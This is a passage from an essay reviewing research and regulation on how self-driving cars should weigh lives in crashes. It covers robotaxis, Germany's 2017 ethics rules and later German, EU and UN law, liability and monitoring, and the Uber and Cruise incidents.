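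Bovesi, Calabretto and colleagues (2025), in *The autonomous vehicle dilemma*, compared reactions to human drivers and AVs among 353 people from several countries. Participants preferred the human drivers' decisions, and Bovesi and colleagues suggest that people give different weight to saving the most lives when they judge humans and AVs. This casts some doubt on Study 5's finding that people see a sacrifice as about equally moral whether a driver or a program makes it.

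Across these studies, people fairly consistently prefer to minimize deaths among many strangers. They are reluctant to buy a utilitarian car when it is described in some ways, but how reluctant they are depends on how researchers ask the question. In the British price experiment, the way the question was asked even changed the direction of the effect.

### Hiring a ride instead of buying a car

The 2015 surveys asked about buying a car, but people can now ride in an AV without owning one. In a robotaxi service, the operator owns the cars and chooses one program for the whole fleet. A passenger can't choose a self-protective car while everyone else rides in utilitarian ones, so the temptation shown in the table disappears. After the trip, the passenger may also cross the road in front of another of the operator's cars, so the program affects them as a pedestrian too.

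That makes riders somewhat more like the participants in Martin and colleagues' experiments who could be either passenger or pedestrian. Those participants were more willing to buy the utilitarian car and to ride in it. But the experiment compared two points of view and did not test whether hiring a car differs from owning one. Liu's participants reported whether they would use the cars, and they still leaned towards the self-protective ones. Hiring probably changes who can act on the wish for protection without weakening the wish itself.

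The operator of a self-driving taxi service can choose whose safety its cars put first. It might attract riders by favouring them, and its engineers may be inclined to do so anyway. In *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff cite evidence that experts in the self-driving car industry favour saving passengers more strongly than the general public does. They also say the industry is very reluctant to discuss the question, because any position could alienate either its customers or everyone else. But an operator has a reason to protect pedestrians that a private owner does not have. It needs permission to run its service on public roads, and outrage over a pedestrian's death could end its business in that city.

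If companies don't disclose how they program their cars, riders would have to judge the cars by their crash records. In their chapter on the ethical opt-out, Bonnefon and colleagues imagine one car whose crashes kill two pedestrians for every passenger and another whose crashes kill seven pedestrians for every passenger, and ask whether many consumers would choose the second. For robotaxis, this question is more realistic than whether to buy a car that might drive into a barrier.

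The regulation paradox might also be milder for hired rides. Someone who turns down a robotaxi because of the government's rule may take a human-driven taxi instead and change their mind the next day, while someone who decides against buying an AV may keep a conventional car for another ten years.

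## The advice to manufacturers and regulators, and how it has fared

A carmaker can learn from surveys what people would resent or refuse to buy, but someone still has to choose a rule and take responsibility for it. The essay recommends discussing machine ethics openly, writing a new social contract for the roads, and preparing the public for crashes. Since 2019, lawmakers have acted on much of the first two recommendations, though they have not always followed the surveys.

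### Deciding "as a community"

Awad, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ask "all stakeholders" to decide together what is right and wrong, and then to make sure that machines, unlike humans, "unerringly follow the agreed-upon moral preferences". This extends the argument that a manufacturer has time to deliberate that a driver in an emergency lacks.

Germany had already tried to reach such an agreement, though the essay does not mention this. In 2016 its transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, a group of 14 people under Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. The members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop, a consumer advocate and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission published 20 rules in 2017.

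Rule 7 requires a car to accept harm to animals or property if that prevents injury to a person, which matches one of the strongest preferences found in the Moral Machine experiment. Rule 9 contradicts another, the preference for sparing the young, by prohibiting any distinction based on age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Rule 9 is harder to interpret on whether the number of victims should matter. It forbids offsetting victims against one another, but adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The members disagreed about this. In their report, they argue that a program that lowers everyone's risk equally is in everyone's interest as long as nobody knows who the victims will be, but they refuse to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several.

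Rule 8 of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving conflicts with the idea of following preferences unerringly. The commission held that a choice between two lives depends on the specific situation, so nobody can program it in a way that is beyond ethical question. Under German law, a human driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several others acts unlawfully, but is not necessarily culpable. A court judges culpability afterwards, when it knows the circumstances, while a programmer has to write the rule in advance without knowing them. If the commission is right, a machine that always applies the agreed preference will sometimes apply it in situations where it does not fit.

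In August 2017, the German government adopted an action plan to implement the rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. Some of the rules became law in the Act on Autonomous Driving, which took effect on 28 July 2021 and allows driverless cars in defined areas, according to the law firm Luther. These cars must have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority and does not weigh lives by personal characteristics. The legislature left out the ban on offsetting victims against one another, and CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany* notes that the law does not explicitly prohibit quantitative assessments.

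A 2022 decree added that a car must not rank the safety of people outside it below that of its occupants. This requirement is nicknamed the "Mercedes rule" because a company representative had said that self-driving Mercedes cars would put their occupants first. In August 2022, the European Union adopted very similar rules in its regulation for approving fully automated vehicles.

| Choice | Moral Machine visitors | German ethics code, 2017 | German law, 2021–22 | EU approval rules, 2022 |
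|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans or animals | Humans | Humans | Human life has highest priority | Human life has highest priority |
| Young or old | Young | No distinction | No distinction | No distinction |
| More or fewer people | More | No offsetting, but general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |
| Passengers or people outside | Slightly favour pedestrians | Those who create the risk must not sacrifice the uninvolved | People outside must not rank lower | People outside must not rank lower |

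Lawmakers thus sided with the commission against the survey on age. Their rule is also easier to implement, because a car can always ignore age, whereas a rule that used age would require the car to estimate it. They gave carmakers no explicit rule about how many people are at risk, where the survey evidence is strongest. The rule about passengers matters most for the essay's social dilemma, because it bars self-protective cars from the European market whatever customers want. But it does not require a utilitarian car, since a car that always brakes in its own lane, whoever is in front of it, would seem to comply too.

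Bonnefon, who co-wrote the essay, went on to chair a group of experts advising the European Commission. In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020) decline to define the right outcome of each dilemma. They treat dilemmas as an extreme case of managing risk, partly because it is hard to say exactly when ordinary driving becomes a dilemma. By default, they accept what the car does in the crash if it followed the report's ethical and legal principles until then and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the situation.

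Most of the ethical work then falls on ordinary driving. For each group of road users, the experts compare its share of the harm with its share of the time spent on the road:

relative harm = share of harm ÷ share of person-hours on the road

If cyclists accounted for 5% of the hours and 20% of the deaths, their figure would be 4. Regulators could then require AVs to slow down near cyclists or give them more room, as long as total harm to other groups did not rise above its current level. Program A, the hypothetical program with the more even spread of deaths, would do better on this test unless cyclists made up the large majority of traffic.

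The experts also suggest that cars might take more care around young children, whose movements are hard to predict. This would protect children without treating their lives as worth more, and might partly satisfy Moral Machine visitors' wish to spare the young.

### Responsibility, monitoring and trust

The "new social contract" in the essay's second recommendation covers who is responsible for different kinds of accidents, how monitoring and enforcement will work, and how everyone involved can come to trust the system. The essay does not say who should write it. It argues that societies have spent more than a century refining the laws for drivers, pedestrians and manufacturers, and that AVs will probably bring an equally large change in much less time.

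The essay says that society trusts the present traffic system. In 2017, Shariff and colleagues made the more careful claim that rules, norms and punishments maintain "just enough trust" to keep the system tolerable. The earlier claim fits the rest of the argument better, since the case for AVs is that human drivers cause so many crashes. It also sets a more realistic goal for AVs, which may not need much more trust than people now place in other drivers. People share the road with strangers who may be tired or drunk, because the law limits the danger and usually makes someone pay after a crash.

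German law partly answers the question of responsibility by requiring a driverless car to have a Technical Supervisor, a person who can intervene in an emergency. According to CMS, this person does not count as a driver and so does not have a driver's liability, but may still be liable under general tort law. Lawyers in Germany and the EU are discussing whether to shift more liability to manufacturers and system providers. The EU's approval rules already make the manufacturer responsible for the driving system's safety throughout its lifetime, even after approval, but they do not settle who compensates an injured cyclist.

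Bonnefon and colleagues separate four questions that the essay combines in the phrase "who bears responsibility": who must prevent harm, who must explain a crash, who deserves blame, and who pays. A no-fault insurance scheme, for instance, could compensate a victim quickly without settling whether a manager had ignored a known defect. The experts want to avoid both impunity and scapegoating.

The law on monitoring has become very detailed. European Union rules require a car to record collisions, system failures and the start and end of emergency manoeuvres, along with the time, position and software version. The recommended storage is 2,500 entries, or about six months of use. But the rules don't require a record of the alternatives the car rejected. An investigator could learn when a car swerved and which software it was running, but probably not whether the program gave extra weight to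 the passenger's safety. Authorities have to check that through tests and the manufacturer's design documents.

So far these rules cover only small fleets, because a manufacturer may register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted that limit only for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h, and left the rules on weighing lives unchanged.

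Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN vehicle forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026. They require manufacturers to run a safety management system and to present a safety case, a documented argument that their driving system poses no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a proposed UN technical regulation that would also require virtual, track and road tests, and reporting once the cars are in use.

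UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists trust among governments, industry and the public as one of the rules' aims. It also notes that the widespread automated driving predicted a decade ago never arrived. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called them a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

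The United States combines federal and state rules. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) draws on the crash reports that companies must file with the federal road safety agency and on California's annual reports of when test cars disengage their automated driving. These reports help regulators find faults, but they give no guidance on how manufacturers should divide risk between passengers and pedestrians.

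### Preparing the public for crashes

The essay's last recommendation is to encourage public discussion of how much AVs will reduce passengers' absolute risk. Suppose a passenger's yearly risk of dying is 50 in a million in a conventional car, 5 in a self-protective AV and 6 in a utilitarian one. The utilitarian AV is 20% more dangerous than the self-protective one, which sounds alarming, but it is 88% safer than the conventional car, and the essay recommends publicizing this second comparison.

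In 2017 this was a remedy for one fear, that a car might sacrifice its own passenger. The essay also recommends it against "outsized media coverage" of accidents, a problem for which Shariff and colleagues had separate advice. They told companies to warn people that crashes will happen, to present AVs as still being perfected, and to be open about improvements to the software. They expected that vivid coverage would make people overestimate the danger, and that people would lose faith in an algorithm faster than in a human who made a similar mistake.

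They also predicted an even larger reaction the first time an AV killed a pedestrian. Six months later, in March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver on board killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The commentary had cited an American Automobile Association figure that 78% of Americans feared riding in an AV. In the association's later surveys, that share fell to 63% in late 2017, rose to 73% in April 2018, and was 61% in early 2025. The 2018 rise fits the prediction but does not seem to have been permanent, and a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, also in March 2018, may have contributed to it.

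According to Chen and colleagues, investigators found that the Uber car had detected the pedestrian about six seconds before the collision but kept reclassifying her, and that Uber had disabled the car's factory-installed emergency braking. People who trusted the company less after learning this were responding to evidence. The essay came out 20 months after the crash but still discusses fear of rare accidents mainly as a bias to correct.

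The fall in passenger risk was also still a forecast in 2019, and for deaths it takes a long time to confirm. The European Union rules suggest a limit of about one death per ten million hours of operation. At exactly that rate, the chance of seeing no deaths in T hours is

e^(−T/10,000,000),

which drops to 5% after about 30 million hours. A fleet of 1,500 cars, each driving 12 hours a day, would need about four and a half years without a death to show with 95% confidence that it met the limit.

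Injuries are more common than deaths, so researchers can gather evidence about them sooner. In 2025 researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas. They found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death. This supports the essay's optimism about safety. It also suggests that the recommended message is too narrow, because pedestrians have little reason to care how safe an AV is for its passengers.

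Awad and colleagues report no sign of a worse attitude towards AVs among people who had already heard of the dilemmas, or among those who first met them in the experiment described earlier. This offers some reassurance to any company worried that open debate about crashes will scare customers away, though reading about an imaginary crash is a much milder experience than seeing news of a real one.

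The essay leaves out several other proposals from the commentary. One was to appeal to buyers' wish to look virtuous. The Toyota Prius, a hybrid car with a distinctive shape, lets its owners display their concern for the environment, and an AV might similarly let its owners appear safe, smart and considerate. This might work for private cars, but robotaxi passengers have less to display.

The commentary also suggested that politicians offer "fear placebos", cheap, highly visible gestures that calm the public without reducing the benefits of AVs. This is the hardest proposal to defend. A gesture that reassures people without making them safer works only as long as they misunderstand it, and those who find out will have reason to doubt the next announcement.

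The proposal to better explain the car's decisions would have been more useful to the essay's readers. Shariff and colleagues argued that passengers need enough information to predict what a car will do, but that too much detail can make them more anxious. They called for research on what to tell passengers and on how AVs should communicate with pedestrians and other drivers. The European expert group later made a similar recommendation, asking for explanations that ordinary people can follow and decisions that investigators can trace.

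### A process without an algorithm

Awad and colleagues explain how to reach a decision but don't say which program to install. They are partly being prudent, since they want policy experts rather than a referendum to settle such trade-offs. A marketing magazine would also have been an odd place for four researchers to choose an algorithm for the world's cars.

But manufacturers have to install some algorithm, and the essay could have given them some limits without choosing one. The German rule against distinguishing by age had already been public for more than two years. A manager who saw only the essay's chart, which showed a strong preference for sparing the young, might have planned a feature that German law would prohibit 20 months later.

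The advice also assumes that people should end up accepting AVs. Shariff was open about this in 2017, when UCI School of Social Ecology's *The moral thicket slowing adoption of driverless cars* quoted him on the need to "reach mass adoption as soon as possible", because people die every day without driverless cars. If the cars are much safer, this is a good reason to want them on the road. But promoting adoption is a different aim from helping the public decide, since a neutral debate might end with "not yet" or "not on this street". Bonnefon and colleagues come closer to neutrality in the European report, which says that people should have the means to question these services and refrain from using them.

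The same campaign can serve both aims if companies publish the bad news along with the good and let outsiders check it. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, failed to do this. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. Three weeks later California suspended the company's driverless permits, saying among other things that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise later admitted that it had left the dragging out of a crash report to federal regulators. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.
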